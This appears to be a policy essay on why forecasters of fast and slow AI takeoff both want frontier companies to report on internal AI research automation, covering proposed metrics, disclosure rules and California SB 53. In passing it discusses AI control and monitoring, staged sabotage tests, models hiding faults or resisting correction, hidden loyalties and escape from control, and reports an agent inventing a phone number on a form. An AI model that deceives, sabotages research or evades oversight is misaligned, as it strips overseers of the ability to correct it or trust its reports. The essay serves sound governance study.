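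Point 9 is about governments' own expertise. The authors want officials to be able to track the "progress and diffusion" of AI capabilities, which covers the main interest of each side. They also want governments to evaluate models (especially where national security is involved), coordinate defenses that people outside the AI companies have to put in place, and respond to new developments.

AI R&D automation itself comes up in point 11. The authors observe that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are openly planning to automate their own research as fast as possible. The fast-takeoff authors expect an intelligence explosion to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks, such as a lack of data from the real world. Both sides think that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because secrecy would obstruct oversight and coordination. They want governments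 to watch for it, and they want five kinds of information to "flow quickly out of the companies and to the public":

- the latest trends in AI capabilities
- the guidelines and constraints that companies try to instill in their models
- the techniques they use for alignment and control
- safety incidents
- evaluation results relevant to these subjects

This list leaves out how much of a company's research AI is doing and how much faster the research goes as a result. That speedup would be one of the most direct signs of the explosion that point 11 warns about. Capability trends are a less direct sign, and they would come late if a company reported only on its released models.

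The authors also give no figure for a worrying speedup, no schedule for reports beyond "quickly", and no threshold at which a company or government would have to act. They don't say what a government should do if it discovers an explosion under way. They also don't discuss trade secrets, or whether fast public disclosure might help a competitor or a hostile state. Some of this is probably vague because people who differ so much about what automation will do would struggle to agree on a threshold. But the vagueness left most of the practical work undone. CSET's 14 indicators, which Larsen helped to write up and which came out two months later, were much more specific about what to measure.

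### An earlier agreement on transparency

Kokotajlo had already made a more specific proposal in October 2024, when he and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, recommended four measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The two had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed a few weeks earlier. They disagreed more about regulation than about takeoff, and both were deeply uncertain about how capable AI would become. Both feared that companies might build systems of world-changing capability "more or less entirely in secret", and thought the status quo was closer to this than they would like.

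Under their main proposal, a company would have to tell the public when it first observed a major new capability in a model it was developing, but not how it had achieved it. The federal government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted companies to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Companies would also publish safety cases, which are arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Because the safety cases would cover internal models, companies could remove sensitive details. No regulator would have to approve them. For whistleblowers, they suggested starting from the protections in the final version of SB 1047.

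TIME's proposal therefore includes an event that triggers disclosure and some way to protect commercial secrets, both of which the 2025 statement lacks. The trigger is fairly weak, because each company would define what counts as a major capability in its own safety plan. The 2025 statement adds independent audits, incident reports and a larger role for governments. Neither document lists a company's research speedup among the things to report.

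### The disagreements they kept

The two sides disagree about control more than the wording of point 6 suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in September that controlling AI without solving alignment was possible and did not seem "particularly hard". They meant methods such as auditing, monitoring, and limiting what an AI system can access. The AI Futures Project thought such methods would help at first and buy time, but would fail against superintelligence. It borrowed a joke from computer security that a good password protects you from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. In its view, you need an opponent that capable not to want to harm you. Both sides could still sign the practical advice to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

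A footnote in the joint statement reprints Narayanan and Kapoor's admission, from their guide, that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They also warned in the guide that if they were wrong, they would more likely be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

This is a real concession, but it is hard to use as a test. AI already helps improve AI, and neither side specified how much more it would have to do to count as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people may not know, even afterwards, whether someone has built AGI. Without an agreed measurement, each side could look at the same laboratory and keep its existing view.

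### The promised metrics

Kapoor and colleagues recognized this problem. They ended by calling for metrics that would show in advance which of the two futures was coming, and said they were already working on such metrics together.

The five signatories do not appear to have published a joint set of metrics since. When AXRP asked Lifland what the AI Futures Project had done since *AI 2027*, he described its forecasting model, its blog posts and a new scenario, but did not mention joint metrics. He said he would like someone to measure research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, because he thought a fast intelligence explosion would probably depend on it. As far as he knew, nobody had publicly studied how quickly AI's research taste improves as models become more capable in general.

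The closest successor came mainly from the slow-diffusion side. In April 2026, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduced CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks in real settings. Its 17 researchers had varied expectations about AI and included Narayanan, Helen Toner of CSET and Steve Newman, but no one who wrote *AI 2027*. Carlini commented on the first task's design, and Kokotajlo took part in conversations that informed the project.

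For that task, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of its login credentials. It also invented a phone number for the application form. The experiment cost about $1,000. Only about $25 went to building and submitting the app, and most of the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied.

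The second CRUX study was more relevant to the dispute about automated research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing power to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The original authors then graded the results, in what the study calls a shadow evaluation. This setup imitates a mechanism in many forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which researchers hand whole projects to AI and decide whether the results are useful.

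The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the human authors' early ones. When those ideas failed, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half their model credits unspent. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, although that agent used up its credits in just over two days.

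This is a better way to tell the two futures apart than another coding benchmark. It tests how well AI chooses and abandons ideas, for which CSET knew of few good tests, and researchers can repeat it with new papers and newer models. It also resembles the long, open-ended projects that METR's superforecasters said would change their minds. However, the sample is only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written them, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed that some of the core team were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was imminent, which might have affected the design or the interpretation. They published the reviews and many of the logs so that others could check their work.

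A failed shadow evaluation doesn't rule out a large research speedup either, because a company's researchers can supply the judgment while AI does the engineering. Outsiders can also test only the models they can access. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model for this purpose, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D.

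## Why opposite forecasts lead to the same request

Outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use, so both groups need the companies to report on the rest. Their reasons largely differ. Fast-takeoff analysts fear what could happen inside a company before outsiders find out. Slow-diffusion analysts mostly want to check the companies' claims and prepare the rest of society, though they also want the reports in case their forecast is wrong.

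### The fast-takeoff argument

Daniel Kokotajlo made the case most directly in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI that equals the best humans at every cognitive task may well exist before 2030, and its developer could use it to automate AI research.
2. The developer could keep this secret for months, and would want to.
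3. During those months, a few dozen people would judge whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.
4. Such a small group, working in a hurry, would probably miss something serious. Even if it didn't, it would have unprecedented power over everyone else.
5. Public reports would warn outsiders of the acceleration, let them check the safety work, and make power harder to abuse.

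Companies should therefore report what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe.

Kokotajlo guessed that companies already had new capabilities for three to nine months before announcing them. He expected leaders to lengthen that gap because they would fear a public backlash, fiercer competition or a government order to stop. He cited the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Officials hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He also expected the company to tell the White House, because a president who knew the secret would be inclined to see a whistleblower as a traitor.

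Engineers can find and fix most faults in the ordinary way, but Kokotajlo feared that the group would miss those that lead an AI system to hide the problem or resist correction. One such fault could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its makers, and he expected hurried, automated development to produce several. Someone who trusts ordinary controls will not accept this argument, but the worry about power doesn't depend on it, because AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would still let a handful of people dominate everyone else. Ball and Kokotajlo had already written in TIME that such secret knowledge would be a "power imbalance" at odds with republican government.

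The argument's weakest point is the assumption that a company could build such a system in secret. Kokotajlo conceded in a footnote that this would be hard if the AI had to learn from millions of interactions with customers, and said that it would be "great" if he was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need something like those interactions. If they are right, a secret intelligence explosion is much less likely.

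The AI Futures Project has since put more emphasis on the quality of decisions. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a 2026 supplement to its newer scenario, lists better decisions by governments and companies as the main reason for openness, and protection against abuses of power as the second. When companies keep their research secret, officials can get up-to-date technical advice only from the people they are trying to regulate. Open training records would also help outsiders find hidden loyalties, which are goals that a company or government has secretly trained into a model.

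### The slow-diffusion argument

Narayanan and Kapoor have not set out their reasons in one list, but their writings support this argument:

1. Outsiders cannot easily check what companies say about AI, and impressive abilities often matter less in practice than they seem to.
2. Governments need good evidence before they restrict what people and companies may do.
3. Nobody can predict AI's social effects well, so institutions must notice new risks early and adapt.
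4. The slow-diffusion view may be wrong, especially if AI begins to improve itself.

Companies should therefore disclose enough for outsiders to test their claims, prepare for new risks, and notice if the forecast is failing.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A fuller report could show whether research also sped up or whether the extra code just moved the bottleneck elsewhere. Usage data can also lower expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, less than 1% of users used them on any given day.

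Their demand for evidence comes partly from how they think about uncertain risks. In a passage the AI Futures Project quoted, they compared catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. They thought research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind fears of misalignment hold for real AI systems. Until then, they didn't want governments to limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

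The AI Futures Project replied that this treats uncertainty as safety. In early March 2020, some people thought a COVID pandemic was too speculative to worry about, and by the time they had proof, it was too late to prepare. The two examples support different policies in the meantime, but both support measuring early.

Narayanan and 19 co-authors also published an article in *Science* on evidence-based AI policy. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, the group urged policymakers to help scientists reach a consensus. Demands for evidence can become an excuse for delay, as they did when tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warned against postponing transparency rules for this reason. Postponing them is especially bad because they would produce much of the evidence policymakers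 want before making other decisions.

Slow-diffusion analysts have a reason to want disclosure even if AI research never accelerates, because it can help a society become more resilient, meaning better able to absorb shocks and recover from them. A hospital can't prepare for a new kind of cyberattack if it learns about it only when it is attacked. In the joint statement in Asterisk, both sides agreed that transparency would be useful even without recursive self-improvement or strong AGI.

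The slow-diffusion side now also wants early warning for itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit whose work will include testing claims about recursive self-improvement. They want to find out quickly if AI starts doing open-ended research well.

Dean Ball made a similar request without relying on either forecast. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he argued that officials who tried to write standards for AI development would probably make safety worse. He would therefore leave the details to the companies, but he did not want the public to trust them blindly.

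### What a report is worth

A small example shows why people with very different forecasts can want the same report. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a government must decide whether to impose emergency precautions on AI companies. The precautions cost 30 units, whether or not they are needed. If AI research is accelerating rapidly, doing nothing leads to 100 units of damage, all of which the precautions would prevent. Acting therefore makes sense if the probability of rapid acceleration is above 30/100, or 30%.

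A skeptic who puts that probability at 10% expects 0.1 × 100 = 10 units of damage from doing nothing, so she would not accept a loss of 30 units to prevent it. A believer who puts the probability at 60% expects 60 units of damage, so he would act.

Now suppose a report could reveal the truth. The skeptic sees a 10% chance that it would persuade her to spend 30 units on precautions and avoid a loss of 100. That would save her 70, so the report is worth 10% of 70, or 7 units, to her. The believer sees a 40% chance that it would show him he can skip the precautions and save 30, so it is worth 12 units to him.

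Real reports are less reliable. Suppose a report gives a warning 80% of the time if research is accelerating rapidly and 10% of the time if it isn't. After a warning, the skeptic's probability of rapid acceleration rises from 10% to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 47%. That is above her 30% threshold, so she would now act.

| | Skeptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the report | 10% | 60% |
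| Decision without the report | Wait | Act |
| Probability after a warning | 47% | 92% |
| Probability after no warning | 2% | 25% |
| Expected cost without the report | 10 | 30 |
| Expected cost with the report | 7.1 | 27.6 |
| Value of the report | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The skeptic's expected cost of 7.1 combines a 17% chance of spending 30 after a warning with a 2% chance of losing 100 because the report misses a real acceleration. If the report costs 1 unit to produce, both analysts should want it, even if they still disagree about what it will show.

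### When a report is worth nothing

A report is useless for a decision if nothing it could contain would change that decision. With the numbers above, this is true for anyone whose starting probability is below about 5% or above about 66%, including anyone practically certain of either forecast. The believer is fairly close to the upper limit.

An unreliable report can leave people's decisions unchanged even when they are open to persuasion. Suppose it gives a warning 60% of the time if research is accelerating and 30% of the time if it isn't. After a warning, the skeptic raises their probability of acceleration from 10% to 18% and still waits. Without a warning, the believer lowers theirs from 60% to 46% and still acts.

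Even a reliable report can do more harm than good. If the harm came to 4 units, neither analyst would want the report. Kokotajlo used to think that openness was harmful on balance, because announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind when he concluded that they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. Other harms, such as lost trade secrets, depend on what a company has to report and who gets to see it.

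### What each side would do with the same report

Suppose a company reported that AI had tripled the speed of its software research. If the computing power needed to train a given model had been halving every 12 months, it would now halve every four. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* recommends treating AI that can do this as very dangerous. Many fast-takeoff analysts would see such a report as a reason to slow the research.

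The AI Futures Project wants to slow AI development in any case. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Under its plan, the United States and China would monitor each other's data centers to verify a slowdown. The public would see nearly all AI research as it happened, but not the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The group expects many methods to leak to secret projects as a result, but accepts this because it considers poor regulation the greater danger.

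Kapoor and Narayanan would use the warning to strengthen defenses. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argued against measures that act on anticipated harms, restrict people who did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. They also doubted that restricting dangerous models would gain more than a few months, because the main techniques for building AI are widely known and openly available models are only months behind the best. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require enriched uranium, which governments can control.

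Kapoor and Narayanan would use those months to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They would also encourage adoption, partly because defenders need to learn to use AI themselves. As a precedent, they cite software that finds security flaws on a scale no human can match. Such tools have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

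Neither plan looks easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested" and the future balance between attack and defense as uncertain. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. The AI Futures Project's plan requires cooperation between rival governments, and the group expects opposition from leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch.

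Both sides worry about concentrated power, but they expect it to come from different sources. Fast-takeoff analysts fear a company that keeps its best AI secret. In a 2025 talk for the World Bank, Narayanan warned that many defenses against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power. The AI 2040 plan tries to avoid concentrating power by publishing algorithms, so that other companies and countries can catch up. But it would also give two governments close control over where frontier research could happen, which seems to be the kind of intervention Narayanan warned about.

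The AI Futures Project also disputes the idea that spreading AI widely helps a society respond to shocks. It argues that after a terrorist attack, a government could tighten financial sanctions more easily through a few large banks than across thousands of cryptocurrencies. Kapoor and Narayanan reply, in effect, that a single point of control can fail all at once. If a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, a country that had relied on restricting them would have few other defenses.

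### If the policies conflict, is the agreement shallow?

A critic could say that the two sides agree to ask for reports only because they have put off the argument about what to do next. One side might use a report to justify restrictions that the other thinks would make things worse.

People who disagree about policy can still use the same evidence. Opposing lawyers argue from the same documents, and both would be worse off if one party could hide them. Some responses are also compatible. For example, a hospital can repair its computers while diplomats negotiate a slowdown. Kapoor and Narayanan, who dislike most restrictions, think testing models before release could be useful because it gives defenders more time. They had earlier argued that there is little hope for radical measures if people cannot achieve the easy ones that both sides support. In 2026, they wrote that the federal government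 had still taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or safe harbors.

The critic has a stronger point if reports trigger policies automatically. The invented example assumed that whoever read the report also made the decision. Suppose instead that a warning would force the government to take precautions that the skeptic thinks cost 60 units. Her expected cost would be 0.17 × 60 + 2 = 12.2, compared with 10 without a report, so she should oppose the reporting requirement.

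The believer has a similar problem if the government relaxes whenever an unreliable report contains no warning. With the 60% and 30% figures, his expected loss would rise from 30 to 38.4 because the government would often miss a real acceleration. Each side therefore has some reason to fear a report that other people will act on. They can agree more easily on a duty to report than on a rule that ties a restriction to a particular number.

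The two groups also agree less as the request gets bigger. A METR staff member wrote in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that publishing nearly all research would radically simplify the governance of AI alignment. That may be true, but the slow-diffusion argument doesn't require so much disclosure. An analyst who wants to test companies' claims needs good measurements, and can get many of them without seeing every algorithm.

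### If each side can explain a report away, why publish it?

The July workshop had found that each side could treat contrary evidence as temporary. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide seems to make this problem worse. They wrote that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more skeptical of their view, because they predict slow effects on society even if AI's abilities improve rapidly.

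That limits how much a report on new abilities could change their forecast. But they accept that recursive self-improvement would count against it, so a report on how a company does its research could matter much more to them than another high benchmark score.

A result should matter more when one forecast predicts it much better than the other does. In the invented example, a warning has to be nearly four times as likely with rapid acceleration as without it before the skeptic will act. Anthropic's figure for code probably falls well short of that ratio, since both sides expect AI to write a lot of code. A sustained rise in the measured speed of research, with people doing less and less of the work, would be harder for the slow-diffusion side to dismiss, especially if that side had said beforehand what speed would surprise it.

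Reports also help readers who aren't committed to either forecast. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that transparency could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted. Ball and Kokotajlo feared that an uninformed public might pass "clueless laws" or fail to act when it should. Some readers don't need a forecast. If a company reports that an AI agent got around a common security control, a hospital that relies on the same control can fix it that week.

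## January to August 2026: deciding what companies should report, and to whom

The joint statement of November 2025 called for information from inside AI companies but didn't specify which numbers the companies should collect. In 2026 several research groups tried to specify them, beginning with CSET's list of indicators in January. In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics and explained how a company could calculate each one. Alan Chan works at GovAI, which researches AI governance. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Helen Toner of CSET both took part in a workshop and survey that informed the paper.

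### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues wanted to know how far companies have automated their AI R&D, how this affects the pace of AI progress, and whether people can still oversee the research. They define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code than people have time to review, or narrow it if AI does some of the reviewing well.

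The table gives their ratings of how easy each metric would be to collect and how sensitive the results would be, for commercial or other reasons.

| Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on tests of AI R&D skills | High | Low |
| Comparison of people, AI, and people with AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Share of staged sabotage that monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
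| Tests for misaligned behavior | High | Low to moderate |
| Fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
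| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute among uses | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute's share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

In a staff survey, researchers estimate how much faster AI makes them at each kind of task, such as debugging or reading the literature, and how many hours a week it saves. Their estimates may be too high while a tool is new and too low once they take it for granted. They may also leave out a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. Even accurate answers are easy to misread. If a researcher used to spend half her time coding and now codes four times as fast, she works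 only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as fast overall.

Controlled comparisons rely less on impressions. An experimenter gives the same research tasks to people alone, to AI alone, and to people working with AI. If AI alone does best, there is more room for automation. If the mixed teams do best, people still add something, but what they add depends on the rules of the experiment. A win for the mixed team is evidence that checking the AI's work helps if that was the person's main job, but not if the person and the AI worked separately on different parts. The choice of tasks can also decide the winner, since AI alone tends to do better on well-defined tasks and mixed teams on long, ambiguous ones. Skilled participants are expensive, and their ability may vary from year to year, which makes trends hard to measure.

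A company could find out how its researchers spend their time by installing software that classifies what is on their screens. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and reviewing its work would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking that researchers do away from the computer, and some staff would reasonably object to it.

A time log can also make automation look smaller than it is. In the project that illustrated Amdahl's law, AI did 80 of the 100 hours' work ten times as fast. If a researcher supervised the AI throughout, she would log 8 hours with AI and 20 without. AI-assisted work would make up only 29% of her logged time, although it was 80% of the original project. The company would need records from before it adopted AI to calculate the 80% figure.

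Compute is easier to audit than thinking, and companies already track it closely. Chan and colleagues would divide it among training, experiments, evaluation, AI use by staff and AI use by customers. Suppose staff use triples from 10 units to 30. If customer use also triples, from 40 to 120, the company has probably just grown. If customer use rises only to 60, the ratio of staff use to customer use has doubled from 25% to 50%, which suggests more automation. But a surge of new customers would lower the ratio even if automation continued.

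Compute's share of R&D spending is easier to report but also easier to misread. A company that spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on everything else has a share of 60%. If the price of compute rises by 50% and the company buys the same amount, the share rises to 69% ($90 million of $130 million) without any automation.

A count of researchers could mislead in the opposite direction. Before full automation, people may become more valuable because they do the work that AI cannot, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it stopped needing researchers.

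For high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, the company would add a short questionnaire to its normal approval process. Staff would say whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged, and how they oversaw it. The answers would show whether AI had moved beyond engineering into the judgment that slow-diffusion analysts expect to remain a bottleneck. However, staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and the questionnaire would not show whether the decisions were good.

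Several metrics are much more useful together. If a company reports no attempts by AI to sabotage its research, its AI may be well behaved or its monitoring may be poor. Staging sabotage attempts helps show which, because it tests how many the monitors catch. If they catch half of the staged attempts and find 10 real ones, the true number might be around 20, assuming that real attempts are no harder to catch.

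#### The pace of research

Most of these metrics measure how much work AI does. The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score tracks progress most directly. If a company needs half as much compute as it did last year, its efficiency has doubled.

This measure has problems too. The computing power needed to score 50% on a test may fall while the best possible score stays at 75%. Some improvements also help more when training uses more computing power. In one comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when training used 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A company could therefore seem to have become better at research when it had only trained bigger models.

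Even a perfect efficiency figure would not give the research speedup, which also requires an estimate of how fast the research would have gone without AI. That estimate has to account for any extra people the company hired and any extra chips it bought in the same year. Controlled comparisons could help, but nobody can rerun a whole year of a company's research without AI.

Chan and colleagues also warn that most of their metrics are trailing indicators, and that progress could jump while the metrics barely move. For example, under Amdahl's formula, if AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast, raising that share from 95% to 99% roughly triples the overall speedup, from about 17 times to about 50 times.

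### Questions about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for companies to answer. They cover any model that does important internal work, such as AI R&D, producing training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. The more common definition of internal deployment includes only models that outsiders cannot use, which would exempt a company that did most of its research with a model it had already released.

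The questions fall into four categories. Under capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models differ from its public ones, give the internal models' scores on a few tests of AI R&D skills, and report how much of its internal computing those models use. Under usage, it would list the tasks the internal models do and say whether they normally run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering. The questions about safety mitigations include what monitoring the company has and whether it has tried to get a model past that monitoring. The governance questions cover which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how staff respond to worrying behavior.

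Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies start with four questions that are useful and fairly safe to answer:

- What worrying behavior does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees any?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to its process for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

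The last question is useful to both sides. A falling proportion would mean either that the company trusted its AI more or that people could no longer keep up. But the list has no question about how much faster research has become. An outsider would have to guess from test scores, compute use, and the gap between internal and public models.

Companies could add their answers to the model cards they publish with new releases. This is convenient, but a company that used AI heavily for research and released nothing for a year would report nothing during that time. Charnock and colleagues prefer separate reports, due whenever internal use changes significantly or after 90 days, whichever is sooner. They leave defining a significant change to later work.

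In a 2026 guide to risk reporting, Oscar Delaney and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy propose that a company update its report when something undermines its last published safety case, according to Charnock and colleagues' summary. A big jump in capability would require a full report, while a quarter with little change might need only a short confirmation that the old case still holds. This would save a lot of paperwork, but it would also let the company judge its own safety case, and Charnock and colleagues worry that frequent changes would tempt companies to rush. They would also require companies to report new uses in AI R&D and other sensitive work, even when the safety case already covers them. Otherwise, research could presumably become much faster without triggering a report, as long as the company still considered each model safe.

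The think tank IFP came closer to asking about research speed. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to help build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, which IFP took to mean the capacity to limit its speed. In August, IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) responded with 23 recommendations, beginning with transparency.

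They want each company to report how quickly its models are improving and how much of that comes from more training compute, better algorithms, better data and other sources. They also want it to report how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI versus by people. If companies published both regularly, outsiders could check whether the contribution from algorithms was growing as AI designed more of the experiments. That pattern would not prove that AI caused the growth, but it would be much better evidence than the amount of code that AI writes.

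### Who should receive the reports

Public reports let anyone check a company's claims, while confidential ones can include more information. CSET suggested general reports for the public and more detailed ones for the government. Charnock and colleagues favor a similar division, and would also let companies share details with trusted outside evaluators. Fist and colleagues generally prefer publication, except for particularly sensitive information.

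Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect some sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals protect individual companies, but they could hide one company pulling far ahead, which is what fast-takeoff analysts fear. If AI had made research ten times as fast at one company and 1.5 times as fast at four others, the average would be 3.2, and a reader could not tell how far ahead the first company was.

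Confidential reports would also give the two sides only part of what they asked for. Kokotajlo feared a small group of executives and officials who knew what the public did not, and confidential reporting might only add a few officials to that group. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside researchers to test companies' claims, but those researchers couldn't read confidential reports. Still, a confidential report is better than none if the officials who receive it have the expertise to notice a problem and the power to act.

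Governments can also ask companies for information or legally compel them to provide it. CSET's voluntary options include informal requests, invited testimony, and work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CSET also mentions the Defense Production Act as a way to compel disclosure. Fist and colleagues recount that the US government used the act in January 2024 to collect information privately from frontier developers, then proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalized it.

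Fist and colleagues would require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, disclose how they manage risk, and publish the principles they train their models to follow. They would leave publishing metrics of AI R&D automation voluntary, and hope that employees and industry bodies will press companies to do it. This is a little strange, since they call companies' automation activities a matter of "extraordinary public interest" and complain that companies disclose little about them. They don't argue directly against requiring these metrics, though one of their general criteria is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

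They are more optimistic about linking reports to action than the invented example of the skeptic and the believer would suggest. They propose defining in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky, then encouraging companies to move people and compute from those to safety research or to spreading the use of existing AI. They argue that people who disagree about how far automation will go might still agree on a threshold. Someone who doubts that AI will ever reach the threshold gives up little by accepting it. But this works only if the threshold is based on something the doubter expects not to happen, so the share of code written by AI would be unsuitable.

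### What reporting might cost

Companies may fear that reports will reveal trade secrets. For example, competitors might infer from a sudden shift of compute that a company has begun a large training run. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly avoid this by publishing summaries, delaying details, or giving exact figures only to regulators and auditors. They point out that companies already disclose a fair amount voluntarily, including Anthropic's estimate of how much a model raised its staff's productivity.

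Fist and colleagues add that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand most of the industry's general technical trends. Until a few years ago, companies published much more. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training data in detail in 2020, and Google published research in 2022 on how performance depends on compute and data. Fist and colleagues would still protect recent breakthroughs that foreign competitors have not made.

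Publishing some information might be harmful because competitors would believe it and act on it. If one company announces that it has moved much of its compute to automated research, others may hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping such figures confidential, which would probably reduce the danger but would also hide one of the clearest signs of automation from the public.

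A legal duty to report could also make companies less candid. Workshop participants with experience in government told CSET that AI companies were quite willing to share information informally. Once the law specifies what a company must disclose, its lawyers may decide what it says about everything else. None of the proposals fully removes this risk. But informal sharing reaches only the officials a company chooses to talk to, and the company can stop whenever the news becomes embarrassing. A narrow legal duty might preserve some of the informal exchange while ensuring that companies report certain facts.

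Voluntary reporting has the opposite weakness, because companies can choose to report only the facts that help them raise money. CSET raised this problem, and Chan and colleagues note that a company may leave out weak test results. Companies might also understate automation if they expected the government to restrict it. The bias could therefore change direction as the stakes rise, so outsiders could not correct for it by always assuming the figures are too high.

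A fixed list of questions and dates would make omissions easier to notice, but someone has to check the records to catch false answers. Chan and colleagues suggest hiring outside organizations to run staff surveys using a standard method, and Charnock and colleagues point to evaluators who have tested companies' safeguards. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new vulnerabilities. But a company that fears publicity might look less hard for problems. Keeping some outside reviews confidential could make it more willing to look.

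Metrics can also become obsolete while the law still requires them. Both tests of AI R&D skills that Charnock and colleagues suggest may soon be too easy for the best models. Legislators can reduce this problem by putting the duty to report in the law and letting an agency update the list of metrics. The agency needs enough staff to do this well, and companies need time to change how they keep records. Some measurements should stay the same for years, even if better ones appear, because tracking a trend requires comparable figures.

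The remaining burden is staff time. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate it, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a process. Later reports could reuse the company's existing test results and safety documents.

### What California law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, directly covers internal use. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws). These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight.

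These companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose and communicate to the office. A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control.

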